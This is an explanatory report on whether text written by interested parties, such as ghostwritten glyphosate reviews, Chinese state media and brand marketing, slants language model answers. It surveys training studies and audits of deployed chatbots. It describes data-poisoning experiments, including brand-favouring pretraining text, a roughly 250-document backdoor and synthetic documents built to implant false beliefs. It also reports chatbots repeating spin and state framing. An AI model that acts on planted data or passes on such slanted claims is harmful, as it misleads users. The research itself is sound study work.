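Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) covers a later investigation by the publisher Taylor & Francis into a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. In its email, Monsanto had named all three as possible signatories for a paper the company would write. Kirkland denies that the 2013 review was ghostwritten and says its authors deliberately ignored suggestions from glyphosate manufacturers. A co-author of the 2015 review stands by its integrity. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and points out that the 2015 review listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

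The original review has defenders too. In an editorial, 66 researchers asked the journal to reverse the retraction, arguing that nobody had shown a scientific weakness that justified it. Bayer maintains that the acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's role. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence of a breach of its ghostwriting policy. Van den Berg has refused to reinstate the paper. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in calling for the retraction of the two later papers, also has a stake, because he has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

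None of this settles whether glyphosate is safe. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it in 2015 as "probably carcinogenic to humans", while the US Environmental Protection Agency holds that it is unlikely to cause cancer in people. A company can ghostwrite a paper whose conclusion is correct, but the retraction removes a reason to believe the review's conclusion, since the review no longer counts as the judgment of three outside experts.

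The case matters for language models because Monsanto's role in writing the review had disappeared from most accounts of its findings long before any training began. If a model's training text included the review, the papers citing it and the Wikipedia articles, the same claim would have appeared in many places, nearly always without mention of that role. Filtering would probably not have helped, because a page-type classifier would label the review as academic writing. FineWeb-Edu's filter removes most product pages but raises the share of academic writing from 2.7% of the text to 9.7%.

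That remains an inference, because nobody appears to have traced the review into a model's answers, though Kaurov and Oreskes note that many AI models train on Wikipedia. One paper also doesn't show how common ghostwriting is. Kaurov told the trade publication AgFunderNews (*Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*) that the review was "just a random paper" for two people studying ghostwriting. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor quoted by TerraDaily, is sure there are many more like it but thinks they are very hard to find without litigation.

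### Openly sponsored research

Declared funding is easier to count, and researchers have often compared the results of sponsored and independent studies. A meta-analysis by Barrios and colleagues (2025) found that sponsored medical studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results in the sponsor's favour. The gap was far larger in observational studies, where researchers watch what happens to people without assigning treatments. This may be partly because researchers have more choices in such studies about whom to compare and what to adjust for.

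Lundh and colleagues (2017) reached a similar figure in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Drug and device studies with industry funding reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often than those of other studies. This last finding comes close to measuring advocacy framing, since a conclusion can favour a product more than the data justify without containing a false number.

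These ratios give a sense of scale, though they don't prove that sponsors distort results, since a company might pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. Suppose half of independent studies of a drug favour it, so that 70% of sponsored ones do. If sponsors paid for half of all the studies, 60% of the literature would be favourable instead of 50%, a much milder slant than in the purifier example.

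Averages over all of medicine can hide topics where interested parties wrote nearly everything. The journal that published the glyphosate review was once an example. According to an analysis that Undark cites, 96% of its papers on tobacco or nicotine between January 2013 and June 2015 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and no longer considers work supported by tobacco companies, but a crawler could still collect the old papers. Many sponsored papers carry a funding statement, which readers can use to adjust their trust, but a news story or web page that repeats the finding may omit it.

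### Paid editing of Wikipedia

There is no evidence that anyone paid the Wikipedia editors who removed the ghostwriting notes. Some other editors are paid to edit, and Wikipedia's terms of use have required them to disclose this since 2014.

The best-documented breach became public in August 2015, when the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, announced that volunteers had blocked 381 accounts for secretly editing the English edition for pay. The operators of the network, which the volunteers named Orangemoody, looked for draft articles that Wikipedia had rejected, many about small businesses and artists, and charged the people concerned to get them published. Some then had to pay again, supposedly to protect the article from deletion. Wikipedia's editors deleted 210 articles, which the foundation described as generally promotional and often biased or skewed.

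The 210 articles were a tiny share of an encyclopedia that had nearly five million. But a Wikipedia article may be one of the few independent-looking pages about a small company, and the company may have paid for it. A corpus audit would count all 210 as encyclopedia text, and deleting them from Wikipedia would not have removed them from copies already downloaded. The case includes only the articles that volunteers caught.

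### Why a count is not an effect

Even a complete record of who wrote the training text and why would not show how the text affects a model. Developers repeat some sources and drop others when they assemble the training mix, so a source's share of a corpus may differ from its share of what a model trains on. And if a model writes like a seller mainly when the prompt resembles a sales page, even a large share of sales copy could have little effect on its answers to neutral questions. Idahl and colleagues have not yet tested whether removing documents with a high commercial-bias score changes a trained model. Myntti and colleagues trained models on different kinds of text, but they tested them on science questions and common-sense puzzles, which do not measure framing.

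Suppose a chatbot tells a farmer that glyphosate doesn't cause cancer. It may have learned this from the ghostwritten review, from the hundreds of papers that cite the review, from Bayer's website, or from regulators and independent toxicologists who reached the same conclusion from other evidence. Researchers would have to compare a model trained with the review to one trained without it to find out whether the review made a difference.

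## Training studies: following interested text into a model's answers

No one has yet made that comparison for the glyphosate review. The fullest attempt at one concerns the Chinese state. In six linked studies that *Nature* published in May 2026, Waight and colleagues searched training data for text that the state had scripted or selected, trained a model on some of it, and checked whether commercial chatbots gave the slanted answers that such training would be expected to produce. The Chinese government is an interested party, though its gain is political rather than financial. Its influence is unusually easy to study because its Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, so researchers can recognise the wording even on sites with no visible link to the state.

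### Finding the state's wording in training data

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that some of the team had earlier identified as following government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

Study 1 looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training corpus that contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. The researchers broke each document into overlapping runs of five words, scored pairs of documents from 0 to 1 by how many runs they shared, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

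About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated media. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about that rate. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. The overall figure can therefore understate the state's share of the text on a political subject by a factor of nearly 15. The researchers found twelve times as many matches to state-coordinated media as to Chinese Wikipedia, using the same matching method and a similar number of source documents.

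Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, though the true figure is probably higher because the researchers may have missed some official sites. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most of the matching documents shared passages with the state's articles but didn't reprint them in full. The researchers think this is mainly because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every official website would still collect most of this text, and a model would be trained on it without any sign of where it came from.

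CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. Study 2 therefore relied on models' ability to sometimes recite text that was repeated many times in their training data. The researchers picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 distinctive of the rest of CulturaX. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether each model produced the rest almost word for word. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

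The researchers tested whether official language is so formulaic that a model could predict the endings without memorising them. They counted how many different endings each opening had in CulturaX. Of the ordinary openings, 44% had only one ending, compared with 6% of the state openings. The state phrases should therefore have been harder to predict, so memorisation is the better explanation.

### Training a model on scripted news

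A model can memorise a slogan without adopting the view behind it. To find out whether the text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues would ideally have trained a large commercial model twice, with and without state media. That was impossible, so in Study 3 they used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They gave it more pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

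- news articles that followed government scripts;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length, with state-coordinated text removed.

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then gave every copy the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They had each copy answer 144 questions about China in Chinese, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have rated the copy's answer as more favourable about half the time.

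After 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% of the time. That is a small amount of text, at most 3.3 million tokens, because the training cut each example off at 512 tokens.

All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, however. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then ordinary web text. Some of the 80% must therefore come from training on Chinese text of any kind, and only the gap between the three versions is evidence about scripting. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web text both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country" whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy". That answer depends on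 the party's own definition of democracy, a choice of vocabulary typical of advocacy framing.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. English answers also shifted somewhat. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, gave similar results. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so post-training in the language of the question may remove some of the slant even when it isn't designed to.

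*Nature* published the referees' reports, and one referee objected strongly to Study 3. The referee argued that it was no surprise the model's answers followed its training, because the experiment fed a fairly small model little besides propaganda, whereas commercial models learn from a huge and varied mixture in which state text is a small part. Waight and colleagues replied that the state's share isn't small on sensitive subjects, as Study 1 had found. They also pointed out that post-training came after the state text, so the propaganda wasn't the last thing the model learned. But they agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce commercial training, and they added that the experiment had another weakness, because the state text came late and models give more weight to text they saw recently.

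The objection is a good reason not to expect an 80% effect in a commercial model. It is a weaker reason to doubt the ranking of the three sets of documents, because all three came equally late and in equal amounts.

### Asking the same question in two languages

Study 3 suggests that a commercial model that has learned from Chinese state media should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Study 4 tested this by putting 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that nine human raters couldn't tell which language each had come from. The raters judged the answer originally in Chinese to be more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

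Using a language model as the judge allowed the researchers to include more models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the larger model had the larger gap. The pattern was the same in Study 5, which used questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, including 822 from conversations with ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

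Study 6 looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Local media there probably supply much of the text in that language about the country's politics. The researchers put 4,941 questions to four models in the local language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government, relative to the English ones. The result was much the same with Spanish in place of English, and with Chinese it held for three of the four models. Questions about named leaders produced much smaller differences, especially for the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

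The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and the companies had retired most of these models by the time it came out, so the team reran its analyses on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science site Good Authority, reports that the findings held. GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, showed the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, so newer training methods had not removed the pattern, whatever its cause.

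### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six results could have another cause, possibly a harmless one. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English. Study 3 gives this some support, since ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable. A model's answers might also vary with the audience implied by the language, or developers might do more post-training on political questions in English than in other languages.

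Censorship is another possible explanation. If a government deletes criticism, the remaining text will be favourable even if the government writes none of it. Waight and colleagues treat both scripting and censorship as state control, so this doesn't threaten their main claim. But it matters when applying the result to companies, because a purifier maker can publish as much as it likes but usually can't delete other people's complaints. Only Study 3 tests the effect of adding text without deleting any, and it resembles commercial training the least of the studies.

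In some countries with a very free press, answers in the local language were less favourable to the government than answers in English. The researchers connect this with earlier work suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative news. Part of the difference between countries could therefore come from critical journalism in free countries rather than flattery in unfree ones.

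The main limits the researchers name are that their collections capture only some of the state's influence on Chinese media, and that they have no commercial model trained without state-influenced text for comparison. They argue that state control explains all six results better than any rival explanation does. This is a reasonable argument that the effect exists, but it doesn't estimate how large the effect is in a commercial model. One comparison suggests that influence through training text is weaker than direct control of a developer. DeepSeek-R1, from a company that China regulates, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the researchers' questions.

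Two of the paper's seven authors declared financial interests in AI-related companies, and one of those two accepted a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* had accepted the paper. An AI company might prefer to see governments blamed for slanted answers, but the paper also criticises the companies' lightly checked training data, and its code and processed data are public.

### Would it work for a company?

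Waight and colleagues expect the same mechanism to work for any large institution that makes a lot of text easy to collect, such as companies, interest groups and religious denominations. They studied states because states have the most powerful media. State outlets often have no paywall because they don't depend on readers' money, while independent newspapers increasingly restrict access. Marketing departments, like state outlets, want their text to be free and widely copied.

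The researchers suggest that an institution's influence will be strongest under three conditions:

1. It produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content.
2. It phrases its key ideas very consistently.
3. It writes in a language that is scarce in training text and that people speak mainly in one country.

The researchers tested part of this hypothesis on a subject far from propaganda: the childhood vaccine schedules that health ministries publish, which are repetitive, official and widely shared. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how old a child should be for a given dose. They focused on the 487 recommendations that differ from American ones. They estimate that GPT-4o gave the national answer about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% of the time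 for a country with 98%. This fits the idea that an institution has more influence when few people elsewhere write in its language.

Even 17% is low, though. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American timing in 51% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The most likely reason is that American text is so plentiful that it outweighs what a ministry publishes in Croatian or Korean.

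A commercial lobby that writes in English meets some of the three conditions. It can reach a critical mass on a narrow subject, as tobacco companies once did in the journal that published the glyphosate review. A trade association with agreed talking points can easily keep its phrasing consistent, but rival companies find this harder because they agree only on claims that help them all. Consistency seems to matter, judging by the implanted facts in *Believe It or Not*.

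The lobby clearly doesn't meet the language condition, because English is the most plentiful language in most training text, and regulators, journalists and dissatisfied customers around the world also write in it. If the hypothesis is right, an English-language lobby should have less influence over a model than the Chinese state has over answers in Chinese. The lobby also lacks the state's power to censor.

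There are two reasons not to dismiss the lobby as a possible influence. First, a trade association in Estonia or Iceland could meet all three conditions if few other people write about its product in Estonian or Icelandic. Second, specialised vocabulary might have some of the same effect as a separate language. In Study 3, the slant spread furthest to languages that shared tokens with the training text. Similarly, a model might draw more heavily on an industry's documents when a question uses the industry's own terms than when the same question uses everyday words. None of the six studies tested this, though it would be fairly simple to do.

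The vaccine results also suggest that American text shapes answers in dozens of languages other than English. If so, a lobby that did succeed in English could affect users who have never read its material.

### Adding brand preferences to pretraining

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the commercial case. The paper is mainly about deliberate manipulation, but one experiment also bears on inheritance because it measures the effect of including a small amount of text favouring one company from the start of pretraining.

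The researchers trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on ordinary web text. They mixed in short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, with reasons such as comfort or reliability. The added text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of all training tokens. To measure its effect, they took sentences praising the favoured company that the models had not trained on, and checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the original sentence or to the same sentence with the company names swapped. Models trained without the added text chose the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time, which is close to neutral.

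When 0.1% of the training tokens favoured one company, the models' preference for it rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. Even 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, raised it by 11 points in the two largest models. This is direct evidence, which corpus audits can't provide, that adding text favouring a company makes a model's predictions favour it when everything else stays the same.

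The effect mostly disappeared after post-training, in which Graf and colleagues trained each model further on example conversations that contained none of the brand text. In the smallest model, 7 of the 19 points remained, compared with less than 3 points in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. When the added text had no labels marking the question and the answer, which made it more like an ordinary web page, the two largest models showed no meaningful effect after post-training.

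This is hard to reconcile with Study 3, in which a 13-billion-parameter model kept a strong slant after post-training. Several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy. The Chinese text came at the end of pretraining and made up all of the added training, while the brand text was a tiny amount spread throughout. Waight and colleagues also did most of their post-training in English and then asked questions in Chinese, and the slant shrank when they did the post-training in Chinese. Finally, one team judged complete answers, while the other compared the probabilities of fixed sentences. For a seller's text in English, with English post-training, the brand experiment is probably the better guide. If so, much of what a model picks up from marketing in pretraining may never reach its users.

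But its largest model is far smaller than commercial models. The trend across these five sizes suggests that larger models lose more of the slant in post-training, though nobody knows whether that continues at commercial sizes.

### Does the count matter, or the share?

According to the mixture formula, a model's preference should depend on the share of text that takes each side. This can be true even though the absolute count seemed to matter in the earlier result, where about 250 documents could compromise a model of any tested size. Those documents installed a backdoor, a special response to a rare trigger phrase. Hardly any other training text contains the trigger, so little competes with the planted documents. New text favoring Boeing or Airbus would compete with the many web pages that already compare them.

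Graf and colleagues report their results by brand text's share of the training data, but their figures also allow a comparison by the amount of brand text. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more brand text at the same share. The table pairs models trained on nearly the same amount of brand text at very different shares.

| Model size | Share of tokens | Amount of brand text | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
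|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | about 260,000 tokens | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | about 280,000 tokens | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | about 2.6 million tokens | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | about 2.8 million tokens | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before post-training, the amount of brand text predicted the shift much better than its share of the training text did. When the amount was the same, a tenfold difference in share had almost no effect. If that held for real marketing, a company's text wouldn't lose its influence just because developers trained on more text about other things.

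This comparison could hide a real effect of share, because the larger models may simply be better at learning from rare text. Each run also used only 40 short texts, repeated many times to reach the larger amounts, while real sellers' pages vary. "Share" here also means the share of all training text, whereas the mixture formula concerns the share of text on the question itself, and Graf and colleagues didn't measure how much of their web text already compared these companies. A better test would keep the number of sellers' documents fixed and vary the number of independent documents on the same product.

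### False facts

Other researchers have trained models to believe specific falsehoods, usually with far more text. They have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model on them in an extra stage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, about 20 million tokens in all. One set made the kind of claim a drug company might have a stake in, giving false information about the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS.

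In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained 25 models on a different false fact each, using 10,000 documents per model. When the researchers argued with them over several turns, these models held on to their false beliefs better than models that had received the false fact in the prompt. A slant from training could therefore be harder for a sceptical user to dislodge than one from a web page the model had just retrieved, although a slant may behave differently from a false fact.

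These experiments can't show whether the count or the share of false documents matters, because they add those documents in a separate stage instead of mixing them into pretraining. They also make the task easier than it would be on the web, because all the documents in each set support the same claim, whereas even a topic full of sales copy usually has a few documents that contradict it.

### A slant that was already there

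All the training experiments above add text that the researchers chose. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examines text that developers had already used, comparing the political stance of documents in Olmo 3's published training data with the stance of the model's answers on a set of policy issues. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.6 to 6.2.

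After pretraining, the model's stance correlated with that of one of its pretraining datasets at r = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After the model trained on example answers, its stance correlated with theirs at 0.96. The paper concludes that the match between data and answers mostly forms by the end of pretraining. A correlation across a handful of issues is weaker evidence than an experiment, and political leaning isn't the same as a financial stake. But the results show that a model's stance correlates with its training text in a realistic mixture, even when nobody has added tens of thousands of one-sided documents.

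In this case, post-training didn't weaken the slant. On five of the eight issues, the example answers leaned more clearly to one side than the pretraining data did. In the brand experiment, the example conversations contained none of the brand text, and the preference faded. This suggests that a slant from pretraining may survive when the post-training examples share it and fade when they don't. For air purifiers, the outcome could depend on a few hundred example answers about household appliances, and on where the people or models that wrote them got their information.

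## Audits of deployed models on topics where money is at stake

Anyone can question a deployed chatbot without knowing how its maker trained it. In 2025 and 2026, several teams did this on topics where companies write much of the text, with mixed results. Models repeated the spin in medical papers and overestimated the pay in AI jobs, but in a small audit about nicotine, the answers were slanted against the industry's products. None of these teams compared topics by how much of the text comes from interested parties, so their audits don't show whether advocacy in the training text caused the slant.

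### Medicine and food

In medical research, spin is a kind of advocacy framing that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. In a sample of trials that found no significant effect on their main measure, about 60% of the abstracts contained spin.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 22 models respond to spin. They used 30 pairs of abstracts about cancer trials. None of the trials had shown a significant benefit on its main measure. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and researchers in an earlier study had edited the other to remove it. In one pair, the version with spin called treatment A "at least as effective" as the alternative, and the edited version called it "not more effective".

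The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, they rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin. Clinicians and cancer researchers who read the same abstracts in the earlier study rated it only 0.71 points higher. The spin also remained when the models summarized the abstracts for lay readers. Three models rated these summaries, and they scored the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin.

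Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. On average, they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97%. But even models that were good at spotting spin gave inflated ratings. The gap fell to 1.14 points when Yun and colleagues told the models to check for spin before rating the treatment. A second test used 150 pairs from other fields, edited by GPT-4o, and the gap without this instruction was 1.99 points. Current models are much stronger than any of the 22 tested and may do better.

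The slanted text was in the prompt, so this experiment tests how models read text they are given and applies most directly to chatbots that search the web. The people who wrote the spin may not have been selling anything, since academics also gain from a positive result.

A broader audit of health advice put 50 prompts to each of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the researchers rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic. The answers were best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Clinics and supplement companies probably write a larger share of the text on the last three subjects, so inherited advocacy framing could explain this pattern. But nutrition science is also less settled than vaccine science, and the researchers worded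 their prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The researchers' own explanation, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), is that chatbots draw on forums and social media, and typically on only the 30% to 50% of published studies that are free to read.

No audit appears to have tested whether chatbots repeat food companies' framing, for example by answering a question about weight gain with advice on exercise and no mention of sugary drinks.

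### Tobacco, alcohol and fossil fuels

The tobacco industry has funded research and published its own material for decades. Expose Tobacco's *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online* argues that language models may have learned from this text, but the article cites no test of the models' answers.

*What do AI assistants tell users about tobacco harm*, a pilot posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with ten questions about nicotine products. It scored the 40 answers against published research, separately for accuracy and framing. 28 answers contained at least one factual inaccuracy, and 35 had framing that was at least slightly misleading.

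Nearly all of this slant was against the industry's newer products. Every assistant correctly answered that vaping is safer than smoking, but the answers often switched to comparing vaping with using no nicotine, which makes the benefit to a smoker look smaller. On heated tobacco, seven of eight answers overstated how much is still unknown. The author had also prepared a list of framings that would favour the products, and found none in the answers.

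Independent experts disagree about vaping, so it isn't clear that the assistants were siding with them against the industry. Cochrane and the World Health Organization, for example, make strongly different claims, according to the author. The pilot is weak evidence because one person without clinical training scored every answer, asked each question only once, and forgot to record whether the assistants had searched the web. Still, the 40 answers don't look like inherited tobacco marketing. Health agencies and journalists also write a lot about vaping, so the industry may not dominate the text on it.

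Alcohol has had less attention. *Content analysis of output from generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Anbari, Maturino and colleagues, 2026) examined answers about drinking and breast cancer, a link that drinks companies have reason to play down. *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) put 25 prompts from a fictional patient to seven chatbots over a simulated week, but it judged clinical advice. No audit seems to compare chatbots' answers about alcohol with the drinks industry's text.

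The campaign group Global Witness tested ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI on climate change. The group told the magazine D+C that none denied climate change outright, but some repeated greenwashing, especially in answers about particular oil and gas companies. They often quoted directly from those companies' websites and press releases. A study in *Environmental Research Letters* found that chatbots stressed governments' responsibility for climate problems and played down that of businesses and investors, according to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*.

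These results fit the inheritance explanation better than the nicotine answers do. However, how much blame oil companies deserve is partly a political judgment, and Global Witness, a campaign group, is not a neutral baseline. A chatbot could blame the companies less than Global Witness does without having picked up the industry's view.

### Brands and investments

Monaco and colleagues found that AI search engines favour popular brands. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that models also favour less obvious ones. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 categories of product and service. Each model named a brand in one conversation, and in another it recommended some brands and then picked one. In 26 categories, the brand that models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. They named Nike but picked Brooks for running shoes, named Chrome but picked Firefox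 for browsers, and named Google but picked DuckDuckGo for search.

This result counts against a simple version of the inheritance claim, in which the company with the most text gets recommended. Models mostly named market leaders, which presumably have the largest marketing budgets. The picks were still well-known companies, so the result contradicts Monaco and colleagues less than it may seem to. It also doesn't rule out advocacy, because Brooks has marketing too. Parikh had no independent ranking of shoes or browsers to compare the picks with.

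In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 567,000 samples covering stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings and portfolios. They found that models systematically favor particular products, and that this bias persisted after they applied techniques meant to remove it. But a bias toward one fund over another doesn't show whose text it came from. No audit appears to have compared chatbots' answers about a cryptocurrency with what its owners and non-owners write about it. Cryptocurrencies would suit such an audit because many people who write about a coin own it and gain if others buy.

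### AI as a topic

AI companies, their investors and many consultants gain if readers believe that AI is valuable and growing. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models without web access 100 questions each about the best options in investment, study, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of the top-five lists, and when it appeared it was usually first. Nobody knows how often AI should appear in these lists, so the researchers also asked for estimates that they could check.

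In one set of estimates, the models estimated salaries for 1,002 AI jobs from US government records and as many other jobs with the same occupation code, state, industry and year. They overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers also swapped the job titles in 495 pairs and kept the other details the same. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, whereas recorded pay was only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs.

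These records contain the prevailing wage, an official going rate for an occupation in an area, which can differ from what the employer pays. If employers pay AI specialists further above the going rate than they pay others, part of the models' apparent error would not be an error. A third experiment avoids this problem by using counts of degrees and other qualifications. In that experiment, the models' overestimates were 28% greater for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes.

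All 11 models leaned the same way on both salaries and degrees. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest three possible causes but didn't test them: enthusiasm for AI in the training text, instructions that tell the model it is an AI assistant, and post-training that rewards ambitious-sounding answers.

Models don't generally favour their makers' products. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. Finke and Casper likewise found that Google's models didn't treat news about Google more favourably. Anthropic's models probably name Claude so often because post-training teaches them that they are Claude, not because they absorbed Anthropic's marketing.

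### Other causes of a slanted answer

If an auditor finds that a chatbot's answers favour an industry, pretraining on the industry's text may be the cause, but there are at least four other explanations.

Post-training can also slant a model's answers. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and the chat version that the same developer made from it. The study gave each model descriptions of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's base model, Qwen 2.5, was close to neutral about China, but its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. An auditor who tested only the chat version might have attributed this preference to Chinese web text.

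After post-training, six of the seven models had shifted in the direction expected from their maker's country or region, although this could be chance. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a preference that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Their result counts against the state media study's explanation, which attributed slanted answers about China mainly to pretraining text. However, that study used open questions about Chinese politics, which give a base model more opportunity to repeat official phrases.

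Parikh also found a large change during post-training in three open models whose makers released a copy after each stage. When a fixed list contained both the brand most models name and the brand most models pick, training on example answers barely changed the preference between them. Preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers which one is better, raised the preference for the picked brand by 11 to 24 points. Yet in 260,000 of these pairs, Parikh found only three where the answer judged better gave the picked brand in response to a request for advice. Other language models had decided which answers were better, and their judgements are the suspected cause. For one of the three models, the judge was GPT-4o, and the model's picks moved 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends.

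Pretraining still played a part, as one base model continued the sentence "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found in controlled experiments that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion already in the corpus, and that preferences can pass from a teacher model to a student model. A slant could therefore come from text by interested parties that only the judge or teacher model was trained on, and searching the audited model's own training text would not reveal the source.

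Developers can also change a model's slant quickly. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that a new version of Grok promoted fringe views on climate in a way earlier versions had not. Web text about climate had presumably changed little between versions, so a change by the developer is a more likely cause.

Retrieval is a second explanation. The chatbots that Global Witness tested quoted company websites directly, which suggests that they had searched for them. But auditors can't assume that a chatbot searches whenever it can. Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available when Parikh asked it about all 42 categories, but never used it. Other parts of the product also matter. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of two chatbots that offer the same sound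 medical advice, but one also lets the user book an affiliated clinic with one click. An audit of the text alone would score them equally.

The prompt can also produce a slant. Trabelsi and colleagues asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", and they cite other research in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. Global Witness later questioned chatbots as two different personas and published the results in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). Meta AI, however, recommended similar sources to both personas, according to Common Dreams (2025).

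The last explanation is that the evidence supports the industry's claims. Firefox may be the better browser for someone who wants advice, and AI jobs may pay more than the official rates.

### What an audit would need to detect inheritance

An auditor should fix the list of topics and questions before seeing any answers. Otherwise the auditor could easily keep the topics on which chatbots sound like salespeople and drop the rest. In *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) took their 12 questions from frequent Google searches about quitting smoking, which also kept the wording close to what people ask. The list should include some topics where interested parties write little and some where their case is strong.

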